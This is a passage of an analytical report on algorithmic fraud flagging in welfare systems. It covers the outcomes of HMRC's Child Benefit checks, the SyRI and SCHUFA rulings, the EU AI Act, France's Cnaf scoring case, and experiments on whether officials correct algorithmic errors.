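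| 40% | March 2026 | About 9,600 of all 23,800 |
| 38% | April 2026 | 9,010 of all 23,794 |
| 39% | July 2026 | About 9,300 of 23,700 closed cases |

The first figure comes from The Detail. PublicTechnology's *hmrc restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) gives 1,109 ineligible claimants, or just under 5%, instead of 1,019, so somebody probably swapped two digits. With either count, the rate was low because HMRC could clear an eligible parent with a payroll record or a phone call but had to wait for people who did not answer. It made most of its ineligibility findings in January and February.

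HMRC's 40% and the auditors' 38% differ because of 507 people whom HMRC had found ineligible but who had asked it to reconsider. The auditors counted those cases as undecided.

Early reports also exaggerated the number of wrong suspensions. In January, HMRC told Parliament that it had resumed payments to 17,048 families, or 71%. It later found recording errors and revised the figure for that date to 12,800, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). By July 2026, it had confirmed about 14,400 families as eligible, or 61% of closed cases. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people investigated (90%) were eligible.

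Even the final figures are uncertain. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so some of those counted as ineligible may have moved house within Britain or given up on the form. Not replying is better evidence here than it was in Michigan, because emigrants may never see the letter and a parent in Britain would probably notice the missing money, but it doesn't prove that somebody has left. HMRC also let parents confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have cleared some who were not entitled. HMRC thinks this explains the lower rate in the rollout.

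Restoring the payroll check would have helped only some of the families. A simpler version that HMRC ran in October and November cleared 5,327 people. Another 8,829 were eligible but had to show it in other ways, and some of them might have been suspended even with the check. The pilot included the check, yet HMRC still suspended 1,411 eligible families, 39% of those it investigated. The larger fault, present from the start, was that HMRC stopped payments before hearing from parents.

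### Repair and compensation

HMRC acted fairly quickly once it recognized the problem. Within two to four weeks, it had restored the payroll check, started accepting confirmation by phone, apologized and given parents four more weeks to reply. It also backdated the payments it reinstated.

By mid-November HMRC had finished 76% of the enquiries into families it later confirmed as eligible, and by the end of December it had finished 93%. About 1,000 eligible families were still waiting at the end of the year, a far longer delay than DWP's advances model typically causes. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long families had gone without payment on average.

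HMRC offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of about £63. It cites the small number of complaints and payments as a sign that claimants' experience was not too bad. This is weak evidence, because people had to ask for the money and prove their loss after having to prove that they lived in Britain. About 14,000 families had wrongly lost payments, and fewer than one in 250 received any compensation.

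### Missing ownership

An internal audit in December 2025 found that HMRC had never made a senior official accountable for the exercise. No committee was responsible for approving the move from pilot to rollout. Operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to drop the payroll check and lengthen the form, and nobody formally assessed the risks. HMRC's earlier equality assessment had predicted only a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible claimants.

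The cross-government board that reviews data sharing under the law HMRC used also failed to catch the change. It had required a pilot before the wider rollout. In June 2025, a month after the workshop, HMRC asked the board to approve the rollout but did not mention the changes. The board approved it based on a pilot that included a safeguard HMRC had already decided to remove.

HMRC considered the payroll check an internal matter, and the rules did not require it to report changes made after the pilot. The board checks whether data sharing is lawful and proportionate and leaves the investigations to the department. The board told the auditors that it would still expect to hear about major changes, and it now asks departments every year whether they have made any.

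The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC:

- reassess the risks, costs and benefits if it can't get the staff it planned for;
- make clear to staff how much risk it will accept;
- measure claimants' experience as well as fraud and error;
- make it quick and easy for eligible people to prove their entitlement;
- study how the risk of fraud and error varies between groups of claimants;
- share the lessons with other departments.

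The first recommendation might have prevented much of the damage, since the decision to drop the check began with a staff shortage.

The auditors still think the method is worth using. Gareth Davies, who heads the office, said HMRC "should not be discouraged" from innovation. This view is reasonable, because HMRC had no reliable way to find people who left without telling it, and the first rollout stopped payments on more than 9,000 ineligible claims. HMRC puts the savings at £60 million. That is about £6,500 per claim, more than four years of benefit for one child, so the estimate must include several years of payments for each family. The projected return of 14 to 1 also counts only HMRC's own spending as a cost, not the time and money that eligible families lost.

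### The restarted checks

HMRC resumed its enquiries in March 2026. Parents now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it decides whether to end the claim. The first form has 15 questions and asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. HMRC checks payroll records first, uses ferry and rail data as well as flights, and leaves out people in Northern Ireland who traveled to Ireland. At first it opened no more than 50 enquiries a week, with a separate team checking every case. It raised the limit to 100 in the second half of April.

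HMRC had opened almost 4,100 cases by 27 July, according to a September letter from its chief executive to the Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). At 100 a week it would have opened fewer than 2,000, so it must have sped up considerably by summer. It had closed only about 650 of the cases by then. HMRC has since made the checks part of its normal work.

Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. Much of this difference comes from the payroll check, which now removes people before HMRC counts them. If the first rollout's figures also exclude the 5,327 people the check cleared, its rate rises to about 51%. The new figures therefore don't yet show that the travel data are better at finding emigrants, though the new rate may rise as HMRC closes the cases of people who have not replied. Eligible parents who answer in time now keep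 getting paid, which is a clearer improvement.

HMRC now expects to save less than its earlier forecast of roughly £350 million over five years. To make up some of the difference, it is considering "extending the time period" for identifying people who may have left, which seems to mean searching further back in the travel records. Marks promises safeguards, including one to exclude absences from before a family was awarded Child Benefit and another to avoid investigating the same people twice.

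## What the law gives a person who has been flagged

A flagged person's rights depend heavily on what the flag led to. The families whose Child Benefit stopped could at least see that something had happened, but many people never find out they were flagged. A Dutch court examined this problem in a 2020 case brought by civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers against the legislation behind SyRI, a government system that linked records to look for benefit and tax fraud.

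### The SyRI judgment

SyRI let municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority, the immigration service and inspectors pool their records for a project, usually in one neighborhood. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, fines and benefits. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the process ran as follows:

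1. A foundation that handled data for municipalities combined the records and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
2. Software gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones. A total that reached the cut-off counted as a potential hit.
3. The foundation decoded the hits and sent them to analysts at the social affairs inspectorate, who removed false positives and judged who was worth investigating.
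4. The minister sent "risk reports" on those people to the agencies in the project. Police and prosecutors could ask for them too.

One example of an indicator was renting several garages in a neighborhood and registering several vehicles in a short time. The government said SyRI only compared existing records using a simple decision tree, with no self-learning software. The court assumed this was true but could not check it, because the government kept the model and its indicators secret even from the judges. The government argued that if it disclosed them, citizens "could then adjust their conduct accordingly".

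Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government that interferes with private life must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the interests of the people affected. The court agreed with the government that fraud was a pressing problem and that the state should use new technology against it, and it did not require proof in advance that SyRI worked.

The legislation still failed for a combination of reasons. Nobody outside the government could see how the model worked or how officials had validated it, so a flagged person could hardly mount a defense. The court also could not tell whether the model discriminated. The government had used SyRI only in areas it considered problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that the system would make links based on poverty or an immigrant background. Analysts checked for false positives, but this did not reassure the judges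 because the analysts' method was also secret.

The government also had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data or flagged them. It announced each project in the official gazette, and people could ask to see the register of risk reports, but they would first have to suspect they were in it. A report could stay in the register for two years. Each agency decided whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed a whole project beforehand.

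The ruling was narrow. The court struck down the provisions on SyRI but left in place the one that let the same agencies pool data in other ways. It judged the legislation rather than any particular risk report, so it did not decide whether SyRI had wrongly flagged anybody. The government did not appeal, and no higher court has tested the reasoning. The judges also left room for secrecy if "further legal safeguards" made up for it. A secret model that an independent body had inspected might therefore have passed.

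### When a score counts as a decision

The court declined to rule on a second argument, that a risk report was an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that this is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

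An automated decision is allowed only if the person has explicitly consented, a contract requires it, or a law authorizes it with suitable safeguards. Benefits agencies mostly need such a law. A person subject to an automated decision can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for a public agency to avoid these rules by having an official sign off each decision. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank then decided whether to lend. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it had made no decision, ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

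According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges relied on two main arguments. The first was the factual point that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The second was that otherwise the bank would owe people an explanation without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA would know but owe them nothing. A benefits agency that buys its scores from a contractor could easily create the same problem.

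In 2025, the CJEU also ruled on how much a company must explain about an automated decision. An Austrian customer had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how the system used their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh the competing interests.

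Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Michigan's examiners would probably have failed this test, because the agency required them to follow the same logic trees as the software.

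### Flags that only start an investigation

Most benefits flags come earlier in the process than a bank's refusal. They lead to an investigation, and an official decides later whether to stop or reduce the benefit. That makes it unclear which decision Article 22 should apply to.

Rotterdam's investigators probably found violations in only about a third of the cases the model selected, so they were plainly not following the score when they decided whether someone had broken the rules. If that is the relevant decision, Article 22 gave the flagged person no protection. But the score almost completely determined whom the city investigated. If the relevant decision is the choice to investigate, Article 22 applies only if an investigation affects the person seriously enough. A request for one payslip probably does not, but a home visit might.

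Suppose EU law had applied to all of these cases:

| What the score or flag does | Example | Automated decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Imposes a penalty with no official involved | Michigan's fully automated fraud findings | Yes |
| Leads to a refusal in nearly every case | The bank loans in SCHUFA | Yes |
| Holds up money until an official decides | New applicants for Dutch childcare benefit | Probably, if the delay causes hardship |
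| Starts an investigation while payments continue | Rotterdam's model | Unsettled |

The Hague judgment gives some support to people in the last group. The court found that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life, even if it led to no investigation or penalty.

A fine in August 2026 supports the third group. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, partly for letting software temporarily suspend drivers it suspected of fraud. A suspended driver earns nothing, and no person took part in the decision, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator, which worked on the case. Uber replied that these suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently removed drivers for fraud without human review, Euronext reports. A benefits agency whose software suspends payments pending a check would struggle to distinguish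 its practice from Uber's unless a law authorized it.

If reviewers reject most flags, the score does not decide who loses money, so people who are wrongly flagged may get no explanation of why officials investigated them. They can still ask for their data and have mistakes corrected under the GDPR's general rules, but national law can restrict those rights to protect fraud investigations.

### The EU AI Act and benefits

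The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, avoids some of this difficulty because it regulates a system according to its purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them, according to the text of the EU AI Act. The reason, given in EU AI Act's *Recital 58*, is that people who rely on benefits are usually in a vulnerable position in relation to the authorities. For a high-risk system, an agency has to do the following:

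| Duty | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Human oversight | Assign staff who have the training and authority to overrule the system |
| Impact assessment | Before first use, identify who could be harmed, how, and what the agency will do about it |
| Registration | Enter its use of the system in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment |
| Notice | Tell people that it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them |
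| Explanation | On request, explain the system's role in a decision that seriously affects someone, and the main elements of the decision |

The right to an explanation is broader than Article 22 because it covers decisions people make based on the system's output. But it still requires a decision, so someone an agency investigates and then clears may have no decision to ask about. The duty to give notice could help that person more.

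Benefits fraud detection probably falls within the Act's high-risk category. The Act's exception for detecting financial fraud applies to the entry on credit scores, not the one on benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of official guidance, includes in this category systems used to determine whether people already receiving a benefit are entitled to it. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm that summarized the Commission's draft guidelines, says a system remains in the category even if an official is involved in the process.

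The European Commission excludes AI that merely indicates which office or person should assess an application, so an agency might also argue that its model only sends some files to an investigator. This argument should fail if the model scores how likely a claim is to be wrong, since that is an evaluation of the person's entitlement. The Act's general exemption for systems that do only minor preparatory work does not cover any system that profiles people.

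The bigger gap is that the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The Act would probably not have covered MiDAS, Robodebt's averaging or the Dutch student-grant rule, which together harmed far more people than Rotterdam's model. Article 22 has no such gap, because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

Outbreak detection mostly falls outside the high-risk category. The closest entries cover sorting emergency calls and deciding which patients to treat first, and software that compares daily counts does neither. A model that searches clinical notes for individual patients could raise different questions, for instance under medical device rules.

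None of this helps a claimant much yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed many of them when it took effect on 27 July. The rules for benefits systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Registration and the right to an explanation are in other parts of the Act, but both depend on a system being high-risk, so people probably can't rely on them before that date either. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing systems comply.

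In December 2026, therefore, the main part of the Act that could affect a benefits model is its ban on social scoring, in force since February 2025. The ban might apply to a model that penalized people for their behavior in unrelated parts of life, but probably not to one that used ordinary benefit records.

The amendment may help auditors sooner. It extends the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The extended basis could cover the data on ethnic origin that Dutch auditors often lacked.

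### The French family benefits case

France may produce the first major ruling on whether a benefits risk score is an automated decision. Its family benefits fund, Cnaf, scores recipients to choose whom to check. The system calculates 13 million scores a month and covers 32 million people, including children, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading the case against the system. In earlier versions of the model, low income or unemployment raised a recipient's score.

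Fifteen organizations asked Cnaf to stop the scoring. Cnaf did not answer, which counts as a refusal in French law. The organizations challenged that refusal before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, on 15 October 2024 (La Quadrature du Net gives the date in a brief). Ten more organizations joined in January 2026. They argue that the scoring breaches Article 22, collects data about far too many people and discriminates. France's official rights defender also told the court that the algorithm discriminates, according to Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026).

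The claimants also obtained an internal Cnaf study from 2025 that, by their account, recognizes the discriminatory effects. Most people who challenge a flagging system don't get evidence this strong. The study covers both the model Cnaf had used since 2018 and the replacement it introduced in January 2026.

Cnaf had refused to disclose the code of the model it was using. It published the new model's code on 15 January 2026, but in a brief filed five days later it still argued that the current code should stay secret, according to La Quadrature du Net. The claimants then asked for the 2018 code, because that version was in use when Cnaf refused to stop. An agency can replace a model much faster than a court can judge it, so the claimants may win a ruling about software that is no longer in use.

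Cnaf calls the new algorithm more transparent. In its press material, Cnaf also reports that it detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024. The new algorithm was not yet in use, so it did not cause the increase.

Minutes of a November 2025 meeting of Cnaf's ethics committee record a "real risk" that a court would treat the scoring as automated decision-making if the score proved decisive, even with a person involved. They also record that Cnaf would find it hard to avoid a debate about choosing people at random.

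Random selection would spread the burden of investigation evenly but increase the total. Rotterdam would need about 1,500 random investigations to find as many violations as it found in 1,000 using its model, so it would investigate about 500 more people without finding a violation.

The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the CJEU, whose answer would apply throughout the EU. They expected a hearing in spring 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net, but the court had apparently still not ruled by November.

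That month the group brought a second case, about checks that start with the police. La Quadrature du Net (2026) says that police ask for several thousand benefit checks a year and need only suspect that someone is claiming unlawfully. Article 22 does not help people flagged this way, because a police officer chose them. The group is instead challenging the agreements and legislation that let police and benefits offices exchange personal data.

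### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The main changes took effect in February 2026. The old rule prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied. The new one generally allows them if the organization tells people about the decision and lets them respond to it, contest it, and have a person intervene. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, which matters for disability benefits.

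The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which is similar to the approach in SCHUFA. But the government can issue regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, and SCHUFA does not bind British courts because it was decided after Britain left the EU.

The change probably makes little difference to most people flagged by DWP or HMRC. Both departments say an official makes any decision to refuse or suspend a payment, so they can argue that neither the old rule nor the new safeguards apply. HMRC's argument is weaker, because its officials suspended Child Benefit with little evidence beyond the travel match.

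Another British law, the Data Protection Act 2018, is a more direct obstacle. It lets a department withhold a person's risk classification in a system that detects fraud against public funds, if disclosing it would prevent the system from working effectively. A claimant who knows about the model and asks for their score can therefore be refused. Britain remains a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so a claimant could use arguments like those in the SyRI case. British courts may consider that Dutch ruling but are not bound by it.

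### What an appeal requires

People can usually appeal only against a decision. A flag, a place on a watch list or a request for documents often doesn't count as one, even if it causes weeks of worry. People then have to wait until the agency stops their benefits or reclaims money. By that time, the argument is about missing payslips or an unreported partner, and rarely about whether the agency had a good reason to select them.

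People also have to know about the decision and the reasons for it. Many in Michigan didn't know about the decisions in their cases. Someone who receives only a total, as with Robodebt, can say that it looks wrong but can't point to the mistake.

A flagged person needs enough time before the deadline to find old records, and an answer soon enough to be useful, which is unlikely for a Universal Credit advance. Even then, people can lose if judges accept the agency's harsh reading of the law, as happened to Dutch parents.

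### Disclosure and gaming

People who want strict disclosure duties argue that every other right depends on disclosure. Nobody can contest a flag they don't know about, and in the SyRI case even the judges could not assess the model, because they were not allowed to see it. Outsiders with access can also find faults that agencies miss or ignore, as the journalists did in Rotterdam.

Agencies reply that disclosure helps fraudsters, as the Dutch government did over SyRI and DWP does over its advances model. They have a point about some details. If a hypothetical model flagged bank transfers above €1,000, people hiding income would move €900 at a time. Organized fraudsters who file many claims could also test which answers avoid a flag.

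But this argument justifies much less secrecy than agencies use it to defend. Applicants who learn that a model uses their age or time in the country can't change either, unless their whole identity is false. Keeping such inputs secret mainly makes discrimination harder to detect. If a model flags mismatches between declared income and an employer's records, the easiest way to avoid a flag is to declare the right income, which is what the agency wants. Publishing error rates and totals would help a fraudster even less.

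A reasonable duty would therefore require agencies to publish their error rates and the general kinds of data they use, and to tell people after a decision that a model had selected them. Agencies could keep exact weights and thresholds from the public but would have to show them to an independent auditor, and to a court if someone sued. The SyRI judgment seems to allow this arrangement. But officials can mislead an auditor, as they misled Australia's Ombudsman over Robodebt.

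Cnaf's decision to publish its code makes the agencies' warning testable. If fraudsters learn to evade the new model, its advantage over random checks should shrink. Cnaf could measure this with a control sample every year.

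## Experiments on whether officials correct an algorithm's mistakes

Agencies often defend their flagging systems by pointing to the officials who review the flags. Researchers have tested how well such officials correct software errors, and the results vary widely. Call screeners in Pennsylvania overrode many bad scores, while caseworkers in Los Angeles followed wrong advice even on questions that most of them could have answered correctly without it.

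An official who accepts a wrong flag has not necessarily shown automation bias, because the official might have made the same mistake unaided. To measure the effect of the software, researchers need a comparison group that gets no advice:

harm from wrong advice = accuracy with no advice − accuracy with wrong advice

### Caseworkers with an unreliable chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for benefits but don't decide who gets them. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food benefit rules, based on mistakes that commonly turn up in official checks. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance, so they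 could set the share of correct ones anywhere from 53% to 100%.

The control group got 49% of the answers right. Caseworkers with a nearly perfect chatbot got 76%, and even those with the worst chatbots (53% to 73% correct) did 8 percentage points better than the control group. But on the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, seeing the wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points, from 38% to about 20%. On the easy questions (only four), it cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

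A correct suggestion raised accuracy on the same 35 questions to 73%. If a share p of the suggestions is correct, the chatbot therefore helps on average only if:

73p + 20(1 − p) > 38

This works out to p above about 34%. The calculation assumes that people follow a bad chatbot as readily as a good one. The caseworkers more or less did, and the correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. The 34% figure doesn't carry over directly to fraud flags, because they aren't multiple-choice questions. Still, many flagging systems have a precision below 34%, and advice that is usually wrong can easily leave a reviewer worse off than no advice.

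The caseworkers had little chance to catch the errors. Gosciak and colleagues had asked them not to look anything up, and they spent about 37 seconds on a typical question. More than a third failed an attention check. The researchers kept those who failed in the main results because real caseworkers are distracted too.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, software has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's past contact with public services. If the score for a child's predicted risk of being removed from home was 18 or higher, the software labeled the case a mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

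The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the model wrong data, often zeros in place of real records. Some families had therefore received the wrong score, though usually not by much. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had seen and done:

| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
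|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15, should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, all others | About 30% |

The screeners were about twice as likely to investigate a family with a middling score if the score should have been higher. If they had simply followed the software, the investigation rates would have been the same within each pair. Among the families they visited with these middling scores, investigators found enough reason to offer services to more than half of those whose scores should have been higher, compared with 15% of the others.

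The screeners were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They still sent investigators to 57% of the families wrongly labeled mandatory, and below the top scores they did not clearly distinguish inflated scores from correct ones. Some of these families may have needed a visit anyway, since many of the errors were small. But wrongly flagged benefit claimants are harmed by inflated scores, so the study is weaker evidence that human review protects them than that it catches cases the software misses.

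The fault also did not affect families at random, so this was not a true experiment. Screeners could have corrected for a wrong score without realizing it was wrong, because they could hear the caller's allegation and open the original records, which were still correct. A family's worrying history would have concerned them whatever the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was important. They also note that the screeners had learned the job before the software arrived, and wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

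### A randomized trial with real families

Grimon and Mills ran a randomized trial of a similar score in a large Colorado county (*Better Together?*, 2025). For 17 months, teams of about five social workers met to decide which reported families to investigate. The software showed them the score for a randomly chosen group of families and withheld it for the rest. The trial covered 4,681 children.

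The teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups, but children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit also improved slightly, but that result is fragile. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), and the researchers had specified the six parts in advance but not the index itself.

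Notes from the meetings suggest that having a family's history summarized in a single score left the teams more time to discuss what had changed. The teams did not get their results by investigating more of the high-scoring families. The score left out the new allegation, which the team had just heard, so the software and the people contributed different information. A benefits official who sees only a flag and the claim behind it, by contrast, may have nothing to add.

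The trial measured whether people made better decisions with a useful model, but not how often they caught the model's errors, because it included no deliberately wrong scores.

### Following advice selectively

Officials may also accept advice mainly when it suits what they already believe. In experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants who were told the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those told it came from a human expert. The experiments tested a narrower question than the Los Angeles study did, because people could be badly misled by both kinds of advice and still show no difference between them. The result is still often cited as evidence against automation bias.

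In a second experiment, the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again regardless of where the prediction came from. The researchers call this selective adherence. They did not find it in a third experiment, which they ran with civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade as memories of the scandal do.

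An experiment with Dutch police officers, *'Just like I thought'* (2023), found something similar using a realistic mock-up of software that predicts crime. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Reviewers like this will reject some of the software's mistakes, but not those that match their own prejudices.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied discrimination in an experiment with 1,411 bank and human resources staff in Italy and Germany. Participants chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, some had advice from a model that ignored sex and nationality, and some had advice from a model that used both and strongly favored men. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model could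 lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as often as others followed the model that ignored sex and nationality.

The incentives probably contributed to this, since participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well and nothing for being fair. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Reviewers in a benefits office that judges them by the money they save could likewise put savings ahead of fairness.

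The fair model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission group, concludes from the study that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because their participants differed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay and earn more by working fast than by working carefully. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing a task from their own field.

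Expertise did not protect the Los Angeles caseworkers, though, and their years of experience made little difference. Training in the use of AI may help more. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, changed their answers in response to advice less often than comparable members of the public. Their training might explain this, but the study did not test the cause. Changing answers less often is also not an improvement when the advice is right.

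Access to independent information looks like the most important difference. The Allegheny screeners had the call and the full records, and the Colorado teams had the new allegation, while the Los Angeles caseworkers had only their memories. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review that found that independent checking is among the most effective remedies for automation bias. No study here varied access and kept everything else the same, so this is an inference from comparing very different workplaces.

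Workload probably matters too. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on software. This is a problem for experiments because people often work under better conditions in a trial than in the office. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave eight Colorado unemployment benefits officials a language model that drafted questions for claimants and employers. The officials worked on old cases, with the model in some weeks and without it in others.

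All eight participants called the model useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per case, and expert reviewers who did not know which drafts had been written with its help saw no clear improvement. The unaided drafts were surprisingly good. The reviewers preferred them to the questions that officials had originally sent in 56% of cases, preferred the original questions in 26%, and rated the rest equal. The participants may have been unusually skilled, but they also had no backlog and knew that someone would read their work. An agency that tests its reviewers this way could easily overestimate how well they will do on a busy day.

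Accountability can make officials more or less likely to correct an algorithm's mistakes. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites evidence that people examine a decision more thoroughly when they expect to have to justify it. But if reviewers have to justify only their disagreements with the software, accepting its answer is safer for them.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He writes that most research suggests people can't reliably provide this oversight. He argues that requiring it makes matters worse, because a government can then adopt a faulty or unjust system as long as someone reviews its output. When the system fails, he argues, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

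Several agencies have used human involvement in roughly this way, including HMRC when it defended its Child Benefit suspensions.

Green wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable at all and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. He does not want to remove people from decisions.

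The child-welfare studies are the best reply to the first part of Green's argument. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills estimate that people using the score did better than the score would have done alone, though they had to infer this because the law did not let them test it. But both studies involved trained staff with time, records and real discretion, and Green could reasonably answer that this is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce first. Researchers planning similar work on benefits registered a randomized trial, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors through Predictive Modeling* (2026), in August 2026.

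Institutional approval also has weaknesses. Allegheny's fault affected a system already in use, so approving the model beforehand would not have protected the families. The screeners did protect some of them. Approval also depends on what the agency discloses, and HMRC did not report a change to its Child Benefit checks. Approval therefore can't replace human reviewers, though Green is right that a reviewer can't make a bad system acceptable.

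### Testing the remedies

The strongest experimental evidence is about hiding the score from officials, and it points against doing so. In a Colorado trial, children did better when the teams discussing their families could see the score. But those teams discussed every reported family, whatever its score. In blind referral, which DWP uses for Universal Credit advances, the model also determines which cases officials review. The trial therefore measured the harm from hiding a useful score. It is still an assumption that officials who can't see a score will reject more wrong flags.

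**Showing officials an algorithm's reasons** has done little so far. Explanations had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust in the software, though the researchers didn't measure how many errors the officers caught. Gaudeul and colleagues showed people how each characteristic, including sex and nationality, affected a recommendation, and people still followed the discriminatory model. Everyone with a model saw these reasons, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done even worse without them. Allegheny's software gave no reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues think reasons might have exposed the false zeros or persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the records.

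Links to the underlying rule or record seem more promising, because they help a reviewer check the answer. Gosciak and colleagues are now testing whether quotations from official policy improve caseworkers' accuracy.

**Seeded test cases** are cases with a known answer that managers slip into the ordinary workload. The Los Angeles experiment shows that planted errors can measure how often people go along with bad advice. It did not test whether planting them makes anyone more careful afterwards. Managers also need to plant a fairly large number of errors. If reviewers reject 30 of 50 planted wrong flags, their measured success rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Managers must plant some correct flags too, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. Reviewers must not be able to recognize the tests, because the Colorado officials worked much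 better when they knew they were in a trial.

Random controls help to measure a model, but none of these experiments tested whether the controls also make officials more willing to reject wrong flags. An agency could test this by making one case in ten a control for some officials and five in ten for others, then comparing how many planted wrong flags each group rejects.

Requiring officials to give written reasons for agreeing with the algorithm, as well as for overruling it, would remove the incentive to agree. In Allegheny, only a decision not to investigate a mandatory case needed approval. Among families whose correct score qualified for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the county started using the software. The score, the label and the approval rule all came in together, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the rule. The Colorado teams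 wrote notes on every family, with or without the score, so the trial can't isolate the effect of writing.

The case for two-sided reasons therefore rests mostly on the older research on accountability. It also depends on someone reading the reasons and on reviewers having time to write real ones. Otherwise, reviewers may repeat the same sentence in several hundred cases.
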